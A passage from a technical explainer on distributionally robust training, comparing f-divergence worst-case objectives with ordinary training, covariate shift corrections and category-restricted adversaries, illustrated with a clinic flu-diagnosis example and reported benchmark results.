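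Sagawa and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. On CelebA they raised the penalty to 1,000 times its usual value, which lowered the robust model's training accuracy from 100% to 95% but raised its accuracy on the worst test group from 41.1% to 86.7%. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached 37.8% on that group, so the strong penalty helped only in combination with the weights. On MultiNLI the strong penalty didn't help, but stopping training early did.

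Early stopping works because weighted and unweighted training take different paths to the same end point. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network told the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the strength of its signal in the labels, and the weights even out these strengths. Zhai and colleagues are less hopeful about real applications, citing two benchmark studies in which reweighting methods did not significantly outperform ordinary training even with early stopping.

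### Losses with a heavier tail

The shift by $\log 9$ in the flu example depends on the exponential tail of the loss. If the loss instead falls like $1/m$, its slope is proportional to $1/m^2$, and gradient descent makes each patient's margin grow in proportion to the cube root of the weight on that patient's loss. The flu patient's margin is then $9^{1/3} \approx 2.1$ times the other patient's, and the boundary stays at −0.35 however long training continues.

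Wang, Chatterji and colleagues proposed such losses in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021). They consider linear models trained on data with one rare and one common class and tested on equal shares of both. In this setting, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough. With the $1/m$ tail, the error goes to zero as the data and the dimension grow suitably, provided the weight on the rare class is roughly the cube of the imbalance. They also trained neural networks on two image datasets, continuing after training accuracy reached 100%. Their weighted loss gave higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy, by up to 9 points.

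So weights can still be useful when a model fits all the training data. However, Wang and colleagues chose the weights to match a known test distribution, while an adversary in an f-divergence ball chooses them based on the losses. The loss Wang and colleagues used is also calibrated, so the second theorem of Hu and colleagues still applies to unrestricted models trained with it.

### Where the result stands

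Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly accepts that robust training and empirical risk minimization reach the same classifier, and works out where this stops applying. In *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, Mor and Carmon (2025) start from the premise that reweighting has little effect at zero training loss. They analyse methods that change the classifier, such as requiring larger margins for rare classes or shifting the scores after training. Both work well in their linear model when tuned, and neither is always better.

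*Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) shows that suitable weights lower the bound on statistical error by a constant factor in selected regions of the data. This does not contradict Zhai and colleagues, who compare the points at which training ends rather than statistical error.

The clearest limit concerns capacity. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study the common practice of retraining only the last layer of a large network, which often leaves fewer parameters than examples. Weights still work there, but the usual choice is too small. Let $\pi$ be the share of the rare class and $\kappa$ the number of parameters per example. For the squared loss and normally distributed features, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

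$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\kappa}{2\pi-\kappa}.$$

When the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and the model has one parameter for every five examples, this gives a weight of 7, compared with the usual 4. The required weight grows without limit as $\kappa$ approaches $2\pi$, which is 0.4 here, and beyond that point no weight equalises the errors. Weighting can therefore fail to balance the classes long before the model has as many parameters as examples.

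## Is the coincidence a failure or a form of robustness?

The worst distribution in an f-divergence ball gives more weight to the examples the classifier gets wrong. This weighting does not depend on how data vary across places, seasons or populations, so the distribution need not resemble any change the classifier will meet in use.

For example, the worst distribution for the clinic's fever rule in a Pearson ball of radius 0.5 lowers the share of feverish patients who have flu from 70% to 38%, and raises the share of other patients who have it from 10% to 30%. A new virus that causes fever could produce the first change. The second would need a different cause, such as a flu strain that rarely causes fever. The worst case requires both changes at once, and both kinds of mistake must become more common by exactly the same factor. The clinic has no particular reason to expect that.

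Much of the worst case consists of label noise. The adversary makes the 30% of feverish patients who don't have flu more common, but no rule that sees only fever can pick them out. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) illustrates this with a regression on a single input $x$. When inputs and labels can shift together, the worst distribution consists of points with high losses, which tend to lie at $x > 0$ because the labels there are noisy. When only the inputs can shift, the worst distribution is concentrated on points at $x < 0$ instead. The joint worst case therefore overstates the loss that a change of inputs could cause. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a similar example with just two distributions, where robust training concentrates on the noisier one.

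### What "too pessimistic" means

Robust training ends up with the classifier that fits the training distribution, a result Hu and colleagues call "too pessimistic." They blame the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately. They also call worst-case error a pessimistic measure of robustness, because it ranks classifiers exactly as ordinary error does.

Pessimism usually means optimising against the worst distribution in a set. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) contrasts this with optimism, which optimises for the best distribution in the set and suits corrupted data. For example, *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) minimises the loss over an f-divergence ball instead of maximising it. This lowers the weight of high-loss examples, on the theory that they are more likely to be mislabelled.

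*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) warns that a decision made for the worst case may perform poorly if the worst case never happens. Robust training with the 0-1 loss avoids this problem because it picks the classifier with the lowest ordinary error.

An optimist would pick the same classifier. Lowering the error rate means putting extra weight on the correct examples, so if $W(e)$ is the worst-case error of a classifier with ordinary error $e$, its best-case error is $1 - W(1-e)$. This also increases with $e$, apart from ties at zero. For a Pearson ball of radius 0.1:

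| Rule | Best-case error | Ordinary error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu only for patients with a fever | 4% | 16% | 28% |
| Flu for nobody | 14% | 28% | 42% |

So pessimism can't be what causes the coincidence. The ball treats all mistakes alike, and so does the ordinary error rate.

The word fits models trained on a surrogate loss better. Their scores shrink towards zero, and the models can also lose accuracy when the model class is limited. Hu and colleagues report twelve comparisons on eight datasets, using linear models and a KL ball. The robust model had the higher ordinary error in all twelve, by 0.1 to 10.5 percentage points.

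### Ordinary error as a certificate

The theorem about the 0-1 loss, which holds for every radius and every f-divergence, can be read much more favourably. Users of robust methods normally have to choose a radius before training. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes this as a dilemma for Wasserstein balls, because a small radius may leave out the distribution the model later faces, while a large one makes the model more conservative. With the 0-1 loss and f-divergence balls, users don't face this dilemma because the same classifier is optimal at every radius. On this reading, ordinary training was already as robust as possible against this set of shifts.

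The closed forms then turn a measured error rate into a guarantee. Suppose a classifier makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 held-out patients. With 95% confidence, its error on the training distribution is at most about 6.3%. Since $W$ increases with $e$, its error is at most 14% on any distribution within a Pearson radius of 0.1, 23% within 0.5 and 31% within 1. These bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence because the measured error is the only random quantity in them.

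Inverting the formula also gives the smallest shift that could raise a classifier's error to a given level. No shift with a Pearson divergence below 0.31 can push this classifier's error above 20%. The calculation needs no retraining and works for any classifier with a measured error. But only the classifier that minimises the 0-1 loss has the best guarantee, and training on a surrogate loss may not find it.

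How much is the guarantee worth? *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* points out that a worst-case guarantee is the best possible by construction, but vacuous if the lowest worst-case cost is very large. With a KL ball of radius 0.5, a classifier with 10% ordinary error has a guarantee of only 50%. The guarantee can also be far from what happens. Here is how the fever rule fares under the two changes from the beginning, the new referrals and the new virus:

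| | New referrals | New virus |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson divergence | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Guaranteed limit on the error | 40% | 29% |
| Actual error | 22% | 25% |
| Lowest error of any rule | 22% | 19% |

The limit holds in both cases, though it is very loose for the referrals, which bring in feverish patients with and without flu in the usual proportions. More importantly, the last row shows that another rule would have been 6 points better after the virus, but no rule would have been better after the referrals. A certificate limits how badly a classifier can do, but it gives no information about whether the user should have chosen a different one.

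### When only the inputs change

The referrals are a covariate shift, and for covariate shifts the fever rule's success is no accident. Let $h^*$ be the Bayes classifier and $h$ any other. At an input $x$, a classifier's error is one minus the probability of the label it predicts. Since $h^*$ predicts the most probable label,

$$1 - p(h^*(x)\,|\,x) \;\le\; 1 - p(h(x)\,|\,x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

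Covariate shift does not change $p(y|x)$, so the inequality still holds after averaging both sides over any new input distribution $q(x)$. Therefore $h^*$ has the lowest error under every $q(x)$.

If a share $s$ of the clinic's patients has a fever, for instance, the fever rule errs on $0.1 + 0.2s$ of them and "flu for nobody" on $0.1 + 0.6s$. No value of $s$ makes any other rule better than the fever rule. The proof doesn't involve a ball or a radius, so it also covers changes of inputs far outside any ball one might have drawn. (It can't help with inputs that never occur in training, since the data don't determine the Bayes classifier there.)

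If the model class contains the Bayes classifier, restricting the adversary to input shifts would not end the coincidence. The Bayes classifier also has the lowest worst-case error over any set of such shifts, so robust training ought to agree with ordinary training.

With a surrogate loss, the argument requires a model that has the lowest average loss at every input. Wen and colleagues say that such a model pointwise dominates the class. For cross-entropy, also called the log loss, the true conditional distribution is such a model. Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3* that any other model's average loss at $x$ is higher by the KL divergence between the true label distribution and that model's, which is never negative.

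Training on the logistic loss may therefore miss the Bayes classifier even when the class contains it. Suppose 70% of patients have a temperature of 37 °C, 5% have 38 °C and 25% have 40 °C. Flu is present in 10% of patients at 37 °C and in 70% of those at 38 °C or 40 °C. A linear model can put its boundary between 37 and 38 °C, which is the Bayes classifier. But the log-odds are not linear in temperature, and ordinary logistic regression, which is fitted mostly to the two large groups, gives patients at 38 °C a 27% chance of flu. It errs on 18% of patients, against 16% for the Bayes classifier. The gap can grow when the mix of temperatures changes. With 60% of patients at 38 °C and 20% at each of the other temperatures, the model errs on half of them, against 26% for the Bayes classifier. Logistic regression trained on the new mix would have found the Bayes classifier.

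### Weights for a known change of inputs

Statisticians have studied this case since Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each training example's loss by the ratio of the new input density to the old one. Shimodaira showed that with a large sample, these weights are best if the model is misspecified, and equal weights are best if it is well specified. At moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie in between.

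That left open whether some cleverer method could beat equal weights in the well-specified case. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that none can by more than a constant factor, under regularity conditions. Maximum likelihood is ordinary training with the log loss. With $n$ training examples, its excess loss on the new distribution is at most of the order of

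$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. Here $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices for the training and the new distribution. The inverse of $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how imprecisely the training data pin down the parameters, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measures how much an error in each parameter hurts on the new distribution. The matching lower bound covers every possible algorithm. Whatever the method, some true parameter near any given one makes its expected excess loss at least a fiftieth of this quantity.

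Even a well-specified model can need more training examples under a shift. In linear regression with 10 standard normal inputs, the trace is 10 without a shift. If the mean of the inputs moves by a distance of 10, the trace rises to 110, so matching the old accuracy takes about eleven times as many examples. Ge and colleagues find the same effect in logistic regression even when the inputs move in a direction that has no bearing on the label, because the method doesn't use the fact that the direction is irrelevant. Importance weighting wouldn't help, because the corresponding quantity is never smaller for a well-specified model. Their analysis of the weighted method also requires a bounded density ratio.

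The result applies to models with a fixed number of parameters. For kernel methods, which are more flexible, Ge and colleagues cite a proof by Ma and others that ordinary training can be suboptimal under covariate shift.

### How wrong the model can be

Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameters while the weighted version converges to the right ones. Their evidence that weighting is optimal is weaker in this case, because the lower bound holds only for specially chosen distributions and model classes.

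Researchers disagree about which case is typical. Ge and colleagues argue that today's large models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. Wen and colleagues wrote in 2014 that "almost all models are misspecified on real datasets", and proposed a test for whether this matters. The test compares the worst-case losses of a model trained ordinarily and one trained against an adversary that can reweight inputs smoothly. If these differ, no single model is best against all reweightings, and correcting for a shift could help. With linear models, the losses differed significantly on two of the ten datasets, one on liver disorders and one on cars' fuel consumption. On both, weighting the training data to resemble the test data lowered the test loss. On the other datasets, it made no significant difference, and sometimes it made things worse. Replacing the linear model with a more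 flexible one removed the significant differences in worst-case loss, which supports Ge and colleagues' point about expressive models.

Even when a class contains an approximately correct model, ordinary training can choose a different one that does much worse after the inputs change. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) considers a class with a model that is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every input, so its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ after any change of inputs. Suppose one forecast is off by 0.1 for every patient, and another is exact for eight-ninths of patients and off by just under 0.3 for the rest. The second has a slightly lower average squared error, so ordinary training prefers it even with unlimited data. If the remaining ninth then becomes the clinic's whole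 population, the second forecast's squared error rises to almost 0.09, while the first's stays at 0.01.

In general the error can grow by a factor of $C$, the largest ratio of new to old input density. Amortila and colleagues avoid this factor with a method that compares each pair of models only at inputs where their predictions differ substantially. The method needs no information about the new inputs, but their results are for regression.

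Flexible models can still have the problem. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) studies kernel ridge regression, which ranges from linear models to very flexible ones depending on the kernel. If the model class doesn't contain the true function, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, and only importance weights give the best approximation for the new ones. If it does, the weighted and unweighted fits both converge to the true function.

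Recent work tries to get the benefits of weighting without first knowing whether the model is right. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) raises the density ratio to a range of powers between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting), fits a linear model for each, and averages the results. If the model is well-specified, the average settles near the unweighted fit. Otherwise, with enough data, it does as well as the best possible average of the candidates. *TILT* (2026) tests its correction on networks that are deliberately too small for the task, and its clearest gains come at the largest shifts. Unlike an f-divergence ball, the averaging method needs unlabelled examples from the new distribution, and a user who has these already knows a lot about the shift.

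### When label probabilities change in a pattern

The coincidence does no harm when only the input distribution shifts and the model is well-specified for its training loss. It is disappointing when the label probabilities shift in a pattern that the user could have described but the f-divergence ball doesn't single out.

Suppose the clinic knows that other viruses cause fevers in some winters, so the share of feverish patients who have flu can fall from 70% to as low as 20%, with everything else unchanged. In the worst such winter, the fever rule errs on 31% of patients. "Flu for nobody" is safer because it never errs on more than 28%, its error in a normal winter. All these winters lie inside the Pearson ball of radius 0.5, since the most extreme has a divergence of 0.36. But robust training over that ball picks the fever rule, because the ball also contains winters in which 60% of patients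 have flu. "Flu for nobody" errs on all of those patients, even though the clinic has no reason to expect such winters.

If the share of feverish patients with flu can fall only to 40%, as with the new virus, the fever rule has the lower worst-case error over the clinic's own set too, 25% against 28%. The two approaches choose different rules only if the share can fall below 30%. In that case, the clinic gets the safer rule only by building its knowledge of winter viruses into the set of distributions. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) calls the design of practically meaningful sets an open challenge.

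## Restricting the shift to known categories of data

The clinic can build its knowledge of winter viruses into the set of distributions by deciding which patients become more or less common together. Hu and colleagues propose sorting the training data into categories and letting the adversary change only the size of each category, instead of weighting every example separately.

### One weight per category

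The idea comes from *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift* (Storkey and Sugiyama, 2007), which compares covariate shift with two other kinds of change. In a class-prior change, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label doesn't. For example, flu might become more common while its symptoms stay the same. In a latent prior probability change, each example comes from one of several sources, and only the proportions of the sources change. Storkey and Sugiyama argue that latent prior probability change covers most real shifts, provided the sources reflect what is known about the problem.

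Their own method is for regression. It infers the sources from the data and needs unlabelled inputs from the place where the model will be used. Hu and colleagues need no such inputs, but the user has to assign every training example to a latent category $z$, a group whose share may change while its contents stay the same:

$$q(x,y\,|\,z) = p(x,y\,|\,z), \qquad q(z) \ne p(z).$$

The adversary then chooses one weight $w(z) = q(z)/p(z)$ per category. Write $R_z(\theta)$ for the average loss in category $z$. The robust problem becomes

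$$\min_\theta \max_{w}\ \sum_z p(z)\,w(z)\,R_z(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_z p(z) f(w(z)) \le \delta,\quad \sum_z p(z)w(z) = 1,\quad w \ge 0.$$

This is the same problem as before, except that the adversary reweights categories instead of individual examples. It can no longer single out the patients a rule misclassifies, because everyone in a category gets the same weight.

Hu and colleagues suggest several ways to choose the categories. The simplest is to use the labels. A user can also split a label into subtypes, such as influenza A, B and C, or group the data by time and place of collection, on the assumption that a shift will affect data from the same situation in the same way.

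### Adults and children

Suppose 90% of the clinic's patients are adults and 10% are children, and the clinic has to choose between two rules. The even rule misclassifies 10% of each group, while the lopsided rule misclassifies 2% of adults and 72% of children.

| | Even rule | Lopsided rule |
|---|---|---|
| Error on adults | 10% | 2% |
| Error on children | 10% | 72% |
| Ordinary error | 10% | 9% |
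| Worst case, full Pearson ball, δ = 0.5 | 31.2% | 29.2% |
| Worst case, categories, Pearson, δ = 0.5 | 10.0% | 23.9% |
| Worst case, categories, KL, δ = 0.5 | 10.0% | 36.7% |

Ordinary training picks the lopsided rule, and so does robust training over the full ball, because a rule's worst-case error there depends only on its ordinary error. With age groups as the categories, robust training picks the even rule, which misclassifies 10% of patients whatever the mix of ages. Against the lopsided rule, the adversary gives children a weight of 3.12 and adults 0.76, so that children make up 31% of patients.

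The even rule is better once children exceed 11.4% of patients, and a Pearson radius of about 0.002 is enough to allow that. It is one point less accurate on the present mix, and eight points less accurate if a children's hospital opens next door and the clinic sees only adults. It therefore protects only against an increase in the share of children.

### Average plus spread

For the Pearson divergence, the worst case has a simple form. The Cauchy–Schwarz step from the example with ten losses works for categories too, and gives

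$$\max_w \sum_z p(z)w(z)R_z = R + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p(z)\,(R_z - R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the ordinary average loss. The second square root is the standard deviation of the loss across categories. For the lopsided rule it is 0.21, so the worst case is 0.09 + 0.71 × 0.21 ≈ 0.239. For the even rule it is zero.

The formula for the full ball is the same, except that it uses the standard deviation across individual examples. With the 0-1 loss, a rule with ordinary error $e$ has variance $e(1-e)$ across examples, which is the sum of the variance between categories and the variance within them. For the lopsided rule, these are 0.044 and 0.038. For the even rule, the whole variance of 0.09 lies within the categories. The full ball penalizes both parts, but the category version penalizes only the variance between categories, which is why the monotone relation between ordinary and worst-case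 error breaks down there. Hu and colleagues say that none of their three theorems holds for the category version.

Hu and colleagues also propose the category worst case as a measure of robustness for any classifier, however it was trained. A user can estimate the two terms by cross-validation to see what $\delta$ does. They suggest raising $\delta$ until the spread is acceptable, "at the expense of a slight increase of the risk term". In their own experiments the increase is not always slight, as the numbers below show.

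### When the formula fails

Like the formula for the full ball, this one holds only if it requires no negative weights. Hu and colleagues say this is often the case for small $\delta$, and they drop the constraint $w \ge 0$ from their Pearson algorithm.

With two categories, the condition is that the radius is at most $(1-s)/s$, where $s$ is the share of the harder category. If the harder category is children, who make up 10% of the data, the radius can be as large as 9. If it is adults, who make up the other 90%, the limit is 0.11.

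Suppose a rule errs on 12% of adults and 2% of children, and its ordinary error is 11%. At $\delta = 0.5$ the formula gives a worst case of 13.1%, which is impossible because no mixture of adults and children has an error above 12%. This happens because the formula gives children a weight of −1.12. In training, a negative weight would reward the model for making more mistakes on children. At the radius of 0.5 that Hu and colleagues use, the formula gives a negative weight with two categories whenever the harder one holds more than two thirds of the data. An implementation should solve the constrained problem instead, which takes little compute with a handful of categories.

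### The training loop

Training alternates between computing the adversary's weights and taking a gradient step on the weighted loss, as it does over the full ball. The loss is now $\frac{1}{N}\sum_s n_s w_s \hat R_s$, where $n_s$ is the number of examples in category $s$, $w_s$ is the category's weight and $\hat R_s$ is its average training loss.

For the Pearson divergence, the weights are

$$w_s = 1 + \sqrt{\delta}\,\frac{\hat R_s - \hat R}{\hat\sigma},$$

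where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation across categories. For KL they are proportional to $\exp(\hat R_s/\gamma)$. The binary search for the temperature $\gamma$ has no solution if the radius is large enough to put all the probability on the hardest category. In that case the adversary simply does so.

Computing the weights takes very few operations, on the order of $mS$ for $S$ categories and $m$ rounds of binary search. On the adult dataset, which has 32,561 examples with 123 features, computing the weights for two categories takes a few dozen operations, while one pass over the data with a linear model takes about 4 million multiplications.

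Large weights use less of the budget under KL than under the other divergence, so at the same radius of 0.5 the share of children rises to 49% instead of 31%. Hu and colleagues advise choosing between the two divergences according to how concentrated one expects the shift to be.

Averaging the loss within each category also protects against single bad records, such as the mistyped temperature. Such a record gets the same weight as the rest of its category, and it raises that weight only by raising the category's average loss. This gives little protection in a category of a dozen patients, where one record can change the average considerably.

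### How much data it takes

Hu and colleagues prove that the category solution on a sample converges to the solution on the true distribution. For a linear model with a regularisation penalty that shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$, the distance between the two sets of parameters and the gap in worst-case loss both shrink at a rate of $N^{-1/4}$. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate of $N^{-1/2}$.

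The slower rate comes from estimating the share of each category. The errors in the estimated shares and in the estimated loss within each category both shrink like $N^{-1/2}$, but the bound contains the square root of the error in the shares, because that error changes which weights the adversary may choose. If the clinic knew the true shares from a population register, only the error in the losses would remain, and the same bound would give the usual $N^{-1/2}$ rate.

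The theorem holds for any sufficiently curved $f$, such as those of the KL and Pearson divergences. It does not cover CVaR, whose $f$ is flat. Hu and colleagues expect that a proof for one particular divergence could reach a rate of $N^{-1/2}$.

### When the coincidence returns

Restricting the shift to categories doesn't always make robust training differ from ordinary training. With a single category, its weight must be 1, so the objective is the ordinary one. With one category per example, the objective is the same as for the full f-divergence ball, so all the earlier theorems apply and the decisions are again the ordinary ones. The method can therefore help only when the number of categories is between these extremes.

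Under the 0-1 loss, restricting the shift to categories doesn't change the worst-case error of any rule in the class if each rule has the same loss on every example in a category. This can happen with far fewer categories than examples. Suppose the clinic sorts its patients by fever and flu together. This gives only four categories, but any rule based on fever gets each one entirely right or entirely wrong. The adversary's best weights over the full ball give every correct example one weight and every wrong example another, so the restricted adversary can still use them. The worst-case error of the fever rule therefore stays at 42%.

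The other condition concerns the labels. Suppose the label probabilities at each input are the same in every category, so that $p(y\,|\,x,z) = p(y\,|\,x)$. Then for any new shares

$$q(y\,|\,x) = \sum_z q(z\,|\,x)\,p(y\,|\,x,z) = p(y\,|\,x),$$

and the shift is a covariate shift. The ordinary solution of an unrestricted model is already the best one for any such shift, so it also solves the robust problem. With the logistic loss even the scores agree, whereas over the full ball they shrink.

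Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result about the features a model learns. They consider the most compact summary of an input that keeps all its information about the label. If only the input distribution changes, and the training data cover every input that can occur, the summary learned from the training distribution is also correct for an ideal distribution in which accidental features, such as backgrounds, have no link to the label. If the coverage is incomplete, the summary can include an accidental feature, such as the green pasture behind most photographs of cows, or miss a useful one.

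When the input determines the label, as it nearly does for a clear photograph of a digit, the label probabilities for that input can't differ between categories. For such tasks, categories can help only because the model is limited or the data are finite. When the input leaves the label uncertain and the categories are the labels, these probabilities always differ between categories, because each category contains only one label. For example, every patient in the category "flu" has flu.

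Restricting the shift to categories can change which rule is best, even with an unrestricted model. At the clinic, 9% of patients have a fever but no flu. Suppose other viruses cause these fevers, and the clinic puts these patients in one category and everyone else in another. Among feverish patients, nobody in the virus category has flu and everybody in the other category does. A Pearson radius of 0.5 lets the virus category grow to 29% of patients or disappear. The fever rule errs on all of the virus category and on 7.7% of the others, so its worst case is 35%. "Flu for nobody" errs on none of the virus category and on 31% of the others, so its worst case is 31%, reached when the virus category disappears. Minimizing the category objective therefore gives "flu for nobody", although over the full ball that rule has a worst case of 60%, compared with 42% for the fever rule.

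That choice would lower the clinic's accuracy by 12 points in normal winters and raise its worst-case accuracy by 4 points. If the radius is below about 0.31, the category objective still selects the fever rule. The radius therefore affects the decision here, unlike with the full ball and the 0-1 loss, so the user has to choose it with care.

The coincidence also returns for models that fit every training example, as Sagawa and colleagues found with known groups.

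### The experiments of Hu and colleagues

Hu and colleagues compared ordinary training, robust training over the full ball and robust training with categories. They used six datasets from the public UCI repository, the MNIST handwritten digits and the 20newsgroups collection of online messages. The datasets range from 748 to 70,000 examples. They trained linear models with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and chose the penalty's strength by five-fold cross-validation. They fixed the radius at 0.5 and averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data.

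They tested two kinds of category. For a class shift, each label was a category. For a sub-category shift, they merged the original classes into fewer labels and kept the original classes as categories. In MNIST, for example, the task became telling odd digits from even ones, with the ten digits as the categories. They merged the 20 newsgroups into seven broad topics.

The table gives error rates in percent for the KL divergence. Each cell lists ordinary training first, then the full ball, then categories.

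| Dataset | Ordinary error | Category worst case |
|---|---|---|
| **Class shift** | | |
| blood | 22.4 / 26.7 / 33.4 | 62.3 / 53.5 / 36.7 |
| adult | 15.3 / 15.4 / 18.7 | 30.4 / 30.4 / 19.1 |
| fourclass | 24.0 / 25.7 / 27.2 | 36.9 / 38.0 / 29.5 |
| phishing | 6.1 / 6.4 / 6.0 | 7.6 / 8.2 / 6.5 |
| 20newsgroups | 28.9 / 30.6 / 34.7 | 44.1 / 45.0 / 40.0 |
| satimage | 25.2 / 30.8 / 32.2 | 39.5 / 47.9 / 39.6 |
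| letter | 14.3 / 15.2 / 19.3 | 36.6 / 34.7 / 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 / 11.5 / 12.7 | 14.4 / 15.9 / 13.8 |
| **Sub-category shift** | | |
| 20newsgroups | 19.0 / 20.6 / 23.3 | 35.6 / 37.8 / 31.1 |
| satimage | 36.4 / 44.2 / 40.7 | 62.1 / 66.2 / 50.5 |
| letter | 17.5 / 28.0 / 34.2 | 52.1 / 60.1 / 43.0 |
| MNIST | 13.3 / 13.7 / 17.3 | 22.6 / 23.2 / 19.9 |

Training with categories gave a lower worst case over categories than ordinary training in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Training over the full ball did worse than ordinary training in nine, which fits the theory that the full ball lets the adversary choose the wrong kinds of shift.

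The clearest success was on Adult, where the category worst case fell by 11.3 points while ordinary error rose by 3.4 points. For the Pearson divergence, the decomposition lets us calculate how much the error varied between the two classes, which shows how this happened. The ordinary model had an ordinary error of 15.3% and a category worst case of 24.9%, so its class errors had a standard deviation of about 9.6/0.71 ≈ 14 points. With categories, the figures were 18.7% and 19.1%, and the standard deviation was below one point.

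Other reductions in worst-case error came with larger increases in ordinary error. On MNIST under class shift, ordinary error rose by 2.7 points while worst-case error fell by 0.6 points. On letter under sub-category shift, ordinary error nearly doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%, while worst-case error fell by 9.1 points. Only a user who expected a shift close to the worst one would accept that. Phishing was the only dataset where ordinary error didn't rise.

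On satimage under class shift, category training showed no gain with KL (39.5% against 39.6%). With the Pearson divergence, it helped on satimage but did slightly worse than ordinary training on letter under sub-category shift (38.9% against 38.0%). The Pearson gains were generally smaller because the adversary can't concentrate its weight as much. On 20newsgroups under class shift, the worst-case error fell by only 0.4 points while the ordinary error rose by 4.9.

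One reason for these failures is that the models minimised cross-entropy, while the table reports error rates. In both cases without gain, the category worst case of the loss still improved, from 1.41 to 1.38 on satimage and from 0.74 to 0.66 on letter. Restricting the adversary removes the coincidence for the 0-1 loss but leaves the gap between a surrogate loss and the error rate.

The surrogate losses also show that some of these models had learned very little. In six of the twelve KL comparisons, the full-ball model had a worst-case loss of 0.69 over its own ball, which is the loss of a model that scores every example zero. Restricting the shift to categories didn't always prevent this. On satimage under sub-category shift, the category-trained model also had a worst-case loss of 0.69 over category shifts. Its worst-case error was 50.5%, much lower than the 62.1% of ordinary training but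 no better than a coin flip, which errs on 50% of examples under every shift.

### Simulated shifts

Hu and colleagues measured the category worst case by reweighting held-out data with the same categories, divergence and radius as in training. The results therefore show that a model trained for a particular set of shifts does better over that set on new data. This was worth checking, because training over the full ball often failed even this kind of test. But the tests don't cover what happens when the categories are wrong, when the shift is larger or smaller than planned, or when the data change for natural reasons.

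Storkey and Sugiyama had come closer to a natural shift. They trained models to predict the fuel consumption of cars from one place of origin and tested them on cars from two others. Every method that allowed for a shift beat a plain Gaussian process, a flexible standard regression method, and their own did best overall. But their method used the inputs of the test cars, which a robust classifier trained in advance would not have.

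In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) used the class-shift version with a KL ball to train ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An ordinarily trained network misclassifies about 24% of the images overall but as many as 80% in some classes, so a change in the class shares can raise its overall error a lot. To test the effect of the radius, they trained with one radius and measured the worst-case error at many others.

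With so many classes, a small batch of images gives a very noisy estimate of each class's loss, and noise in the exponent of the KL weights can make training fail. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the weights slightly at each step instead of solving for them, and they clip the class losses at 2. Performance also fell quickly as the radius grew unless a small constant kept the weights away from zero.

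At large test radii, the network trained this way had a worst-case error about 8 points lower than an ordinarily trained network on the training images, but only about 2.5 points lower on the validation images. A training radius of 0.1 worked best. Larger radii made training unstable and widened the gap between training and validation. The training radius also didn't predict the size of shift that the network could withstand, even on the training images, so a user can't simply set $\delta$ to the largest shift they expect.

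Zhang and colleagues also took the adversary's final weights against the ordinary network and trained a new network with those weights fixed. This did significantly worse on the easy classes and didn't give the same improvement on the hard ones. The fixed weights that could reproduce a robust solution are the adversary's weights at that solution, which differ from the weights that hurt an ordinary network most. They suggest that a network that has to fit the hardest classes from the start underfits.

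Like the tests of Hu and colleagues, these tests used reweighted classes from the original dataset. They show only some robustness to a wrong radius.

### The wrong categories

The more serious risk is that the user groups the data badly. Zhou and colleagues built an example in which no choice of weights can help. Let $S$ be an irrelevant feature, such as the background of a photograph, which takes the values 0 and 1 equally often. In one category, examples with $S=1$ always have label 1, and examples with $S=0$ have either label equally often. In the other, examples with $S=0$ always have label 0, and examples with $S=1$ have either label equally often. If the first category gets share $a$, then

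$$P(y=1\,|\,S=1) - P(y=1\,|\,S=0) = \frac{1+a}{2} - \frac{a}{2} = \frac12.$$

The irrelevant feature is equally predictive at every $a$. To break its link with the label, the adversary would have to give more weight to the few examples that contradict that link, but every category that contains them also contains examples that reinforce it.

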